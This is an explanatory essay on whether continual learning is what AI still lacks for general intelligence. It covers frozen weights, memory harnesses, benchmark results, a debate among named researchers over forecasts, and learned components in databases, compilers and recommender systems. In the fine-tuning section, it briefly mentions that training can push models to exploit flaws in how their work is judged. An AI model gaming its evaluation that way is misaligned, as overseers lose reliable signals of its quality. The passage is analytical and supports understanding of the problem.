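# Is continual learning the missing piece for artificial general intelligence?

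## How AI models are trained and used, and what the claim says

Continual learning is the ability to improve over time from accumulated experience while keeping useful earlier abilities. People do this at work. A bookkeeper, for example, makes fewer mistakes in the twelfth month of a job than in the first. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude don't improve this way, because their developers stop training them before release and months of use don't change the released model. Many researchers think this, more than any shortage of computing power, separates today's AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability. A related claim is that software in general could do far more on existing computers if it learned from its own use.

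### From training to release

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. The weights start random. In pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of passages from an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a training program compares them with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. By the end of pretraining, the weights hold a great deal of knowledge about language and the world, but at this stage the model is better at continuing a document than at following an instruction.

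Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a high score become more likely. For a chat assistant, the scores reflect what human raters prefer; for programming, they can come from running the code against tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits the result to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend).

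Then the developer freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing comes before evaluation so that the model testers examine is the one that ships. The weights stay frozen during deployment, so a user who praises an answer in a chat doesn't change them. This also protects the model from its users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could easily train the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training, because neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

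Developers improve models between releases by collecting feedback, training a new version, evaluating it and replacing the old one. Lessons from deployment therefore do reach the models, but slowly and in bulk, and the developer chooses which to include. The Oxford piece illustrates the drawback with an imaginary coding assistant. The assistant was trained in January, so it has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times. The next version may fix both faults, but the team cannot count on that and has to keep correcting the mistake in the meantime.

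### A rule for learning after release

A compact way of writing down what learning on the job would involve appears in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps, using tools). In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the system's persistent state. The persistent state is whatever the system keeps outside the weights from one task to the next, such as notes, stored cases, saved procedures, and tools it has written. Experience, e, may include records of what the agent did, the results its tools returned, and any corrections or rewards. The update procedure, U, takes θ, s, and e and produces new weights, a new persistent state, or both.

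For a frozen model, the rule becomes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), so the weights stay the same and only the persistent state changes. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes that change. It stores the notes, selects the relevant ones and places them in the context window, which is the text and other input that the model can take into account at once. In current products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, people have designed most of this procedure in advance, though the agent can often choose what to keep.

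People disagree about whether that counts as learning. The Oxford piece reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats memory features as a way of looking things up. Transformer's article does the same, and compares a model with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Research on the problem goes back to 1989, when it concerned only small networks, which could store what they learned only in their weights. The broader sense of the term, which doesn't require changing the weights, arose with language models. In 2020 researchers showed that a large model could pick up a task from examples in its context, and from 2023 others built agents that saved lessons from one attempt for the next.

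The broader sense of continual learning suits the claim about AGI better, because an employer cares whether the work improves, not where the lesson is stored. A growing file of notes fits the rule's notation, but it counts as continual learning only if later work improves and the system keeps its earlier abilities.

### One correction, three places to keep it

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to prepare its monthly travel expenses. The assistant has been converting foreign hotel bills at the exchange rate on the day of payment. In March, the finance manager tells it to use the rate on the day of the stay instead.

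At first the correction exists only in the context window. The model reads it there and applies it to the rest of the March claims, which is called in-context learning. The correction is lost when the session ends, so the manager has to repeat it in April.

The harness can instead write the rule to a file, making it part of the persistent state. In April the harness loads the file before work begins, and the assistant converts the bills correctly with the same model that got them wrong before. This works as long as the harness saved the rule and finds it again, and the rule covers the case. A one-line rule may not cover a deposit paid two months before the stay, for example.

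Someone can also train the model on corrected expense reports until it uses the right rate without a note. The lesson is then stored in the weights, so it takes up no room in the context window and may carry over to cases that nobody wrote down. But removing a bad lesson is harder than deleting a bad note, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one learned habit from a network's weights, as the Oxford piece stresses. A commercial model also serves many customers, and one firm's accounting rule does not belong in all their copies. The firm would need its own copy or an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the frozen model.

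Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, suggest that a model's performance can change a lot while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

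ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. So some of what looks like a model's inability to learn is caused by the harness discarding the model's earlier reasoning. However, these results concern learning within a single game, and do not show whether a model would retain anything useful until the next month's expense report.

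### Two ways to define general intelligence

Whether learning is the missing piece of AGI depends partly on what AGI means, and two approaches to defining it pull in different directions.

One kind of definition is based on what a system can do now, such as OpenAI's long-standing one: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company presented Astra as probably marking the start of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words of the title. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said the same month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and adds that no generally accepted test exists.

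The other approach is to measure how well a system can learn work that is new to it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On its benchmark, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

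Under OpenAI's definition, learning on the job matters only as a means of doing the work, so a frozen model that already knew enough to do most jobs would qualify without it. ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to learn, so a system that could not learn would fail however much it knew. Someone who starts from ARC Prize's definition can therefore conclude that learning is the missing piece with very little evidence about jobs, and I suspect this explains a fair amount of the disagreement.

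### What the score of zero measures

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure the gap, combines the two approaches. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide intelligence into ten abilities, worth ten points each, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. They scored zero on each of its parts: linking unrelated facts, remembering the gist of a story, and recalling something word for word.

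In one test, the examiner teaches the system a named procedure for cleaning a kind of dataset, gives it a week's worth of other experience, and then asks it to clean such a dataset. The rules require a new session and forbid external tools, so that the test measures storage. A frozen model starts that session with the same weights it had before the lesson, so it has no record of the procedure unless the product itself carries notes across. The score of zero is accurate, but it follows almost directly from the freezing and doesn't show how well a system would do with a good set of notes.

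Hendrycks and colleagues would doubt that the notes are an adequate substitute for memory. They call the use of very long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability covers for a missing one. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up over days or weeks, and they criticize searching stored documents on similar grounds. Experiments can test these predictions about how well such workarounds perform.

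Researchers also disagree about how much the zero should count. Because the ten abilities carry equal weight, a system with no lasting memory could still score 90. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores in ways that stop strength in one area from making up for failure in another, so the zero lowers the overall score more. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

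GPT-5 fell 43 points short of the full score. Storage was the largest single gap, but it accounts for only 10 of those points, less than a quarter. The rest came from vision, hearing, speed, working memory, made-up facts and a few gaps in reasoning and knowledge. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to deal with nearly all of these. They considered storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps and thought it would need a breakthrough, though one on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024 and not a new paradigm. Khoja is a co-author of the definition, so this is close to an insider's reading.

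Those scores are for systems now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a storage score for a 2026 model under the same rules. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar profile, which compares a system with samples of people on ten mental faculties, but illustrates it with hypothetical systems.

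### Four propositions

"Continual learning is the missing piece" runs together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. Deployed AI systems learn little from the work they do.
2. This is the main thing that stops them from doing whole jobs.
3. More computing power alone will not fix it.
4. Better learning would make software much more capable on the hardware that already exists.

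The claim that deployed systems learn little should be tested by measuring the gain, which is a system's score with its accumulated experience minus its score without it. A low score on hard tasks is not enough evidence, since a system may fail them for reasons unrelated to memory. The best system in the *Continual Learning Exam* passed 47.67% of the levels with its notes carried forward, but we cannot tell how much the notes contributed without a matching run in which the system starts from nothing each time.

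Even if the gain turned out to be tiny, something else might be keeping AI from doing whole jobs. An assistant that misreads scanned receipts will keep failing at expenses however well it remembers the exchange-rate rule. Testing this proposition means examining the work AI fails to finish and estimating how many failures a remembered lesson would have prevented.

Whether the proposition about computing power holds depends on what "alone" means. A larger frozen model still has fixed weights, so no amount of pretraining can raise its score on a storage test that rules out notes. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero on storage, as the test's design would predict. But larger models may also use their context better and write themselves better notes. If they do this well enough, computing power will have solved the practical problem without any change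 to the weights after release.

The last proposition applies to software in general, not only language models. Software gets more out of the same hardware every year, mostly because people find better methods and release them in new versions. This progress shows that existing hardware could do more than it does now, but it doesn't show that programs learning from their own use would be the way to get there. Showing that would require comparing a program that learns with one that doesn't on the same machine.

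## The argument that learning on the job is the bottleneck, and the replies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, did more than anyone to spread the claim. In June 2025 he published an essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, in which language models' lack of continual learning was the main reason for his doubts. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays (Patel, 2025). These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten and continued to hire people.

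He thinks people are worth hiring less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and get slightly better each time they practise. His video editors became very good by noticing many small things about him and his audience.

Models, by contrast, start each session from the same point. Patel grants that they learn within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them and explains why, its next suggestions are better. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned about his style. A summary carries over only part of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises long sessions, and Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

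Patel's last premise is that feedback doesn't accumulate. A user can keep rewriting the model's instructions, but he compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. Developers can also fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, but someone has to build a practice environment for each part of the job, which his editors never needed.

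Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on the podcast that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel replied that the models would do many subtasks passably, but that no firm could use them as employees.

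The saxophone example makes written notes look less useful than they are. Playing is a physical skill that nobody learns from text, and every student in the story is a beginner. A model that already scores five out of ten is more like a trained player who is new to the band and can often manage an unfamiliar piece from a marked-up score. The example fits better where experts can't put what they know into words, such as an editor's sense of which joke to cut. How much office work depends on such knowledge is an empirical question, and Patel's evidence comes mostly from one office.

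### What slow adoption shows

Patel also argues from the fact that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI. In his second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he rejects the usual explanation that new technology takes time to spread. Firms hire people all the time, although new employees are hard to vet and slow to train. Patel reasons that if AIs were as capable as people, firms would take them on faster than they take on staff, because an AI could read a company's entire message archive in minutes and a firm could copy one it already trusted.

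Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Claude Code is easy to install and as useful to a developer at a big company as to one at a start-up. Yet big companies adopt it months later, because lawyers, security teams and budget holders all have to approve it. The product has the same abilities at both kinds of company, so slow adoption can't show by itself that AI lacks the ability to learn. Patel's experience with his own tools is better evidence, because he was eager to use them and still hired people.

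### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the argument on different grounds in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks the term AGI and the success of pretraining led people to imagine a finished mind that already knows every job. By that standard humans are not AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. Sutskever would rather build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would begin a period of trial and error.

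Sutskever also sees a more basic problem than Patel does. He argues that models generalise much worse than people and need far more examples, so forgetting between sessions is only part of the trouble. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, because they can sense how well they are doing. Evolution may explain some of this, since our ancestors needed sight and movement for millions of years. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. Sutskever infers that people may have a better learning method.

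Amodei agrees it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than any person reads, but he guesses that this doesn't matter. Models start from random weights, while a brain starts with structure from evolution, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning. He says trained models adapt very well to whatever is in their context. The comparison with evolution doesn't address Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming, where evolution gave people no obvious head start. If Sutskever is right, better notes will be of limited help, because the system will still learn too little from each experience.

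### Training skills in one at a time

In the December essay, Patel also notes that AI companies pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments where models learn tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such tasks on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

Patel illustrates the second possibility with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a human assistant can learn both. He attributes a similar view to Richard Sutton,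 a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

One objection is that it costs less to teach a skill once, in training, than to have the AI relearn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underrate how many of a job's skills are specific to one company.

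Amodei instead argues that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from the late 2010s, trained on a narrow range of writing and generalised poorly. Its successor, GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern roughly as a statistician would, although the task was new to it. Amodei expects broad training to have the same effect in reinforcement learning.

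Patel's either-or argument also leaves out timing. A company that expects models to learn like people in three years still has products to sell this year, so it may sensibly teach a model Excel in the meantime. Spending on this training is good evidence that current models don't learn these skills well enough on their own, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

### Reading instead of months of experience

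Amodei mainly disputes the premise that an AI has to accumulate experience to be useful. Broad training gives a model wider knowledge than any employee has, and in-context learning can supply what is specific to the job. A context window of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thinks broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and that they will bring in trillions of dollars of revenue even if they are not.

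Amodei's evidence comes from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei says that lack of familiarity with the code is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and he doesn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because if reading the code is enough, then everything the engineer had to learn on the job was available in the context window.

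Patel and Amodei are both right about programming, but they disagree about how much of other work people have written down or could write down. For a video editor, Amodei imagines an AI that goes through Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, reads what viewers posted and asks the staff questions. The AI would learn a good deal this way, but not why an edit was made if nobody recorded the reason or can explain it. It would also need to take in a lot of material. Patel mentioned contexts of 10 million or 100 million tokens for six months of experience, and said that models reportedly get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research problem.

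He also said that unreliable computer use is one of the actual obstacles to deployment, although scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Patel replied that a model with perfect computer skills would still not get better at his work when he gave it feedback.

### Whether AI has to learn as people do

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the comparison with a human employee. In 2025 he argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that developers need only improve existing models, not copy how people learn, just as engineers with a working aeroplane need only turn it into an airliner, not build a bird. Lambert thinks Patel needs a better system around the model. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model can easily read. Everything he had written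 for the newsletter would come to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing context window, though he had never tried it. He expects that a model with enough context and computing power will appear to learn continually.

Lambert agrees with Patel that language models have no hope of continual learning without such memory features, but the two disagree about whether the features will be good enough. *When Memories Get Good* gives some grounds for optimism. Earlier models tended to bring up stored notes where they didn't belong. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still kept mentioning an irrelevant note about apples, but Claude ignored it. Using notes better is a small improvement compared with learning an editor's job.

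In August 2026, Patel repeated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AIs won't do whole jobs as competently as people if they can carry only text files between sessions. He now imagines an infinite line of saxophone students, each adding to the notes, and says that none of them would ever play well on the first attempt.

### Fine-tuning, and the fleet as the learner

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Patel dismissed fine-tuning too quickly. In a reply posted under Patel's June essay, he guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning can work the same way, whether a colleague or the model itself judges the result. Models are worse at it because they can't judge their own work reliably, especially when training pushes them to exploit flaws in the judgement, and because they learn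 less from each example. Greenblatt considers both differences of degree and says developers are reducing them. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast chores, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of learning on the job was what held AI back in most useful work. In mid-2025, agents could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task. Three hours is too short to learn much on the job, and he blamed the failures on weak agents and plain confusion. Coding agents have improved a lot since then without learning from deployment, which fits his diagnosis. Still, he shared Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

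Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts most of Patel's argument but disagrees about how long the problem will last. He expects AI research to speed up once AI can do all the programming, so that the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take one to three. In his scenario, developers first add fine-tuning every week, then every day, using more and more data from real work, until a better method replaces this stopgap. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers who can't learn as well as a child will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Kokotajlo replied under the December essay that these researchers need only make the usual research process much faster.

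The same reply suggests treating all the copies of a model together as the learner. Suppose an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a skill. Ten thousand copies, each working at a person's pace, would gather that experience in a tenth of the time a person takes. The AI company, or the copies themselves, could then build the training environments and update the model for everyone. Kokotajlo says this won't work for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel's macrophage example is another exception, because only one laboratory prepares its slides in that way. Pooling experience therefore helps least with local knowledge, which Patel's argument depends on.

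### What a learner with many copies could do

Patel expects enormous effects once AI does learn on the job. Copies of a model could combine what they learn, which people can't do, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks this AI might become superintelligent fairly quickly, even without further improvements in algorithms. When Patel put this to him, Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict.

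In his reply, Greenblatt roughly estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected AI companies to be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If an AI learned as much as a person does from the same experience and the same amount of computation, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt therefore thinks that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people, and he warns that efficient learning may need much more computation per lesson.

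Patel also qualified the idea in his December essay. He expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work but the millionth would rarely see anything new. He did not expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market, both for that reason and because competitors would copy the method. By August 2026 he was predicting that the advantage of being ahead would grow, since the best model would attract the most work and learn the most from it. Customers would also find it hard to switch, because a new AI would have to learn their business from scratch. These later predictions don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, but the emphasis has changed.

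### Necessary by definition, or necessary in practice

"AGI needs continual learning" can be a statement about what AGI means or a prediction about what frozen models will fail to do. Sutskever's version is largely a definition, like ARC Prize's, because his goal is a mind that can learn every job. Evidence can't refute a definition, but a definition also gives an employer no reason to expect a frozen model to fail.

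Patel mostly means the prediction. He describes AGI roughly as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and says that frozen models won't get there. But he sometimes shifts to the definition. In his December essay, he approvingly quotes Beren Millidge, who thinks the enormous effort put into training data suggests that models lack a core of learning "that an actual AGI must possess". A model that could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs thanks to that effort would be AGI by Patel's description but not by Millidge's. Patel's forecast for 2032 has the same ambiguity, because it requires AI to learn as easily, organically and quickly as a person. An AI that worked out his taste overnight from ten years of edits could do the editor's job without having learned it the way an editor does.

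The replies also shift the question. Amodei moves from whether AI can do whole jobs to whether it can earn trillions of dollars, which it might do by making human workers faster. Lambert says both that AI will never learn as people do and that the result will be indistinguishable from human learning. These claims are consistent only if one judges learning by its results and not its mechanism. He also quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmarks, who asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from adapting to a new task. For an employer, the important difference is how long the adaptation lasts.

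Patel thinks continual learning is necessary but not sufficient, which is a weaker claim than the slogan that has grown out of his essays. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to be saying then that something else is missing.

### The forecasts

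Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest of the dated forecasts, which Transformer reported in January 2026.

| Who | Made in | What is to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, replying to Patel | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | 2025 | Products manage a user's context better; models then adapt to it rapidly | 2026 for the products, 2027 for the models |
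| Sutskever, to Patel | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | In 5 to 20 years |
| Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Possibly another 5 to 10 years |
| Douglas, in Transformer | By January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | A single model learns on the job | A "good chance" within one or two years |
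| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | AI matches a video editor with six months in the job | About even odds within one to three years |

The forecasters are predicting different things, so their dates differ more than their opinions. Lambert would count a product that handles stored context well as continual learning, but Patel would not. In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026 that fell well short of a human learner. Kokotajlo thought that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about whether automated research would make the solution come sooner.

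Douglas's forecast runs to the end of 2026. In August 2026 Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development, so by Patel's standard the forecast looks likely to fail, though the word "satisfying" leaves room for argument. Amodei's forecast for learning on the job runs until early 2028. He had said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, but he gave no details. Researchers outside the company were more cautious. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it was solving, and learn from the experience without overwriting what it had learned before.

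Patel's forecast depends partly on computing power. The computation used to train the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thinks this can't continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better methods, and he expects the chance of reaching AGI in any given year to fall sharply.

### What would settle it

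Most of the evidence in this debate is analogy, personal experience or what executives say about their own products. The table lists observations that would count for or against each of the four propositions.

| Proposition | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed AI systems learn little from the work they do. | Over months of real work, the gain stays near zero, or far below what a new employee gains from the same tasks and feedback. | A large gain lasts from session to session and carries over to new cases, and the system keeps its earlier abilities. |
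| This is the main thing that stops them from doing whole jobs. | Most failures disappear when someone gives the system the lessons that an experienced employee has learned. | Most failures remain even with those lessons in the context, or frozen models take over whole jobs. |
| More computing power alone will not fix it. | Successive models train on much more computation, but with the same harness their gain hardly rises. | The gain grows with the size of the model and its context until it matches a person's, with no change to the weights after release. |
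| Better learning would make software much more capable on the hardware that already exists. | A system that learns clearly outperforms an otherwise identical frozen one on the same machine, after counting the computation that the learning used. | The advantage vanishes once that computation counts, or ordinary new releases bring the same improvement at lower cost. |

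## Where AI sits in the software stack

Computers run programs in layers, called the software stack, that range from the operating system and compilers (which translate source code into machine instructions) through databases to the applications people use. Products built on language models largely keep AI at the edge of the stack, in a chat window or a programming assistant, and everything underneath is ordinary code that works the same way on its millionth run as on its first. People who argue that better learning would get more out of existing hardware often describe all of today's software this way. That description is wrong about recommendation systems, and it leaves out the ordinary code that AI has improved.

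### The path of one request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens when a developer asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to add an architecture diagram to the file that introduces a project. The request first goes to Codex's harness, an open-source program (AI Engineer, 2026). The harness combines the request with Codex's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the list of folders the agent may write to and any instructions the developer has saved. It then sends everything to OpenAI over the web.

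At the other end, a model server handles the request. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* traces a request through vLLM, an open-source server. One process receives the request, cuts the text into tokens and hands them to a second process. A scheduler in the second process picks the requests that the GPU, the chip that runs the network, will work on next. The GPU computes new tokens, and the first process turns them back into text and streams it to the harness. Much of the engineering goes into sharing the GPU among users. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* covers techniques such as continuous batching, which lets a new request join a group already in progress.

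The model's reply is either an answer or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, the model asks to run a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds. Codex's requests are stateless, so the harness resends the whole history every time. If each of 100 rounds added 1,000 tokens, the harness would send about five million tokens. The server avoids most of the repeated computation by reusing its work on the beginning of the prompt, but only if that part hasn't changed. Codex once had a bug that prevented this reuse by listing some tools in an inconsistent order.

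When the task is done, the project's file has changed and the harness holds a longer record of the conversation. The task does not change the weights or the conventional code that makes up the harness, the model server, the operating systems and the compilers.

Ben Zorn of Microsoft Research and Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst describe a different stack on the blog Computer Architecture Today. They separate "AI Software", which calls a language model while it runs, from "Plain Old Software", which doesn't. In their stack for AI software, the model is at the bottom, where the processor would normally be, and generating a token corresponds to executing an instruction. A controller above it restricts which tokens the model may produce, and another layer assembles prompts and checks the results. So AI is the foundation of Codex in one sense, because the product is useless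 without the model. But the operating system doesn't depend on a language model in return, since it doesn't use one to decide which program to run next.

### Programs with a learned part inside

Some plain software does contain smaller learned parts. The learned database index, which researchers introduced in 2018, is the best-studied example. A database keeps records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and has to find one record without reading them all. A conventional index works through a tree of comparisons. A learned index predicts the position instead:

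position of key k ≈ N × F(k)

Here N is the number of records and F(k) is the share of keys that are no larger than k. If customer numbers are evenly spaced, a single straight line describes F perfectly. For less regular data, the index fits many short lines. In one design, the PGM index, the prediction is never off by more than a fixed number of places, so a short search around it always finds the record.

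*A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (Vashisth and Kemme, 2026) reports that production systems have barely adopted learned indexes, and its experiments suggest why. RocksDB, a data store that Meta, Uber and Netflix use, collects new records in a table in memory and writes the table to disk when it is full. With a gigabyte of memory, a learned index called ALEX+ handled up to three times as many writes as RocksDB's usual index. With a more realistic 64 megabytes, it was no better and sometimes worse. The table filled up about every 0.4 seconds, roughly a third of the time the index needed to adapt to the data. The index then started again from nothing, a very small-scale version of the problem Patel complains about in language models.

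MountDB, a modified version of RocksDB, addresses this by keeping the structure of the old index when a new table begins. Files on disk are easier to index because they never change once written, so their indexes need no later updates. MountDB fits these indexes while it is already writing or merging files. It was up to 1.5 times faster at writing and up to 2.1 times faster at reading than two earlier research systems with learned indexes, but these figures don't show what a user of ordinary RocksDB would gain.

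Compilers have gone further towards practical use. When one function in a program calls another, the compiler can paste a copy of the second function into the first, which is called inlining. This may allow further simplification, but it may also make the program larger, and compilers have traditionally relied on hand-tuned rules to choose. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced those rules with a small neural network in LLVM, a widely used compiler. They framed the choice as reinforcement learning, with the bytes saved as the reward:

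reward = size of caller before − size of caller after + size of the copied function, if nothing else needs it

Trofin and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which function calls the LLVM compiler should inline, or replace with the function's own code. The network made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's existing size-saving setting did, and it still worked well on the same software after months of code changes. But it learns nothing from the programs it helps compile. Trofin and colleagues build the finished network into the compiler and call training during use an "anti-goal", because the same source code must always produce the same output. A user gets a better network only by installing a new compiler.

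### A model that learns every minute

Recommendation systems are the big exception. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training after release. Such a model is mostly a huge table with a row of numbers for each user, video or advertisement. A neural network combines the rows to predict, say, whether a user will click. Monolith matches each click or like with the data the model used when it showed the item, and trains on the pair. Every minute it copies the changed rows to the live system. The neural network's weights change more slowly, so it copies them once a day. If 100,000 rows change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes, a small fraction of a model that takes up several terabytes.

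Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC, the probability that the model ranks an item the user clicked above one the user ignored. On a week of public advertising data, a model that trained on the first five days and then stopped scored 79.43%. A model that kept learning scored 79.66% when updated every five hours and 79.80% when updated every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, the gain over batch training was far larger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the live gain was so much larger or say how old the batch-trained model was, so we can be much more confident that continual updating helps than about how much it helps.

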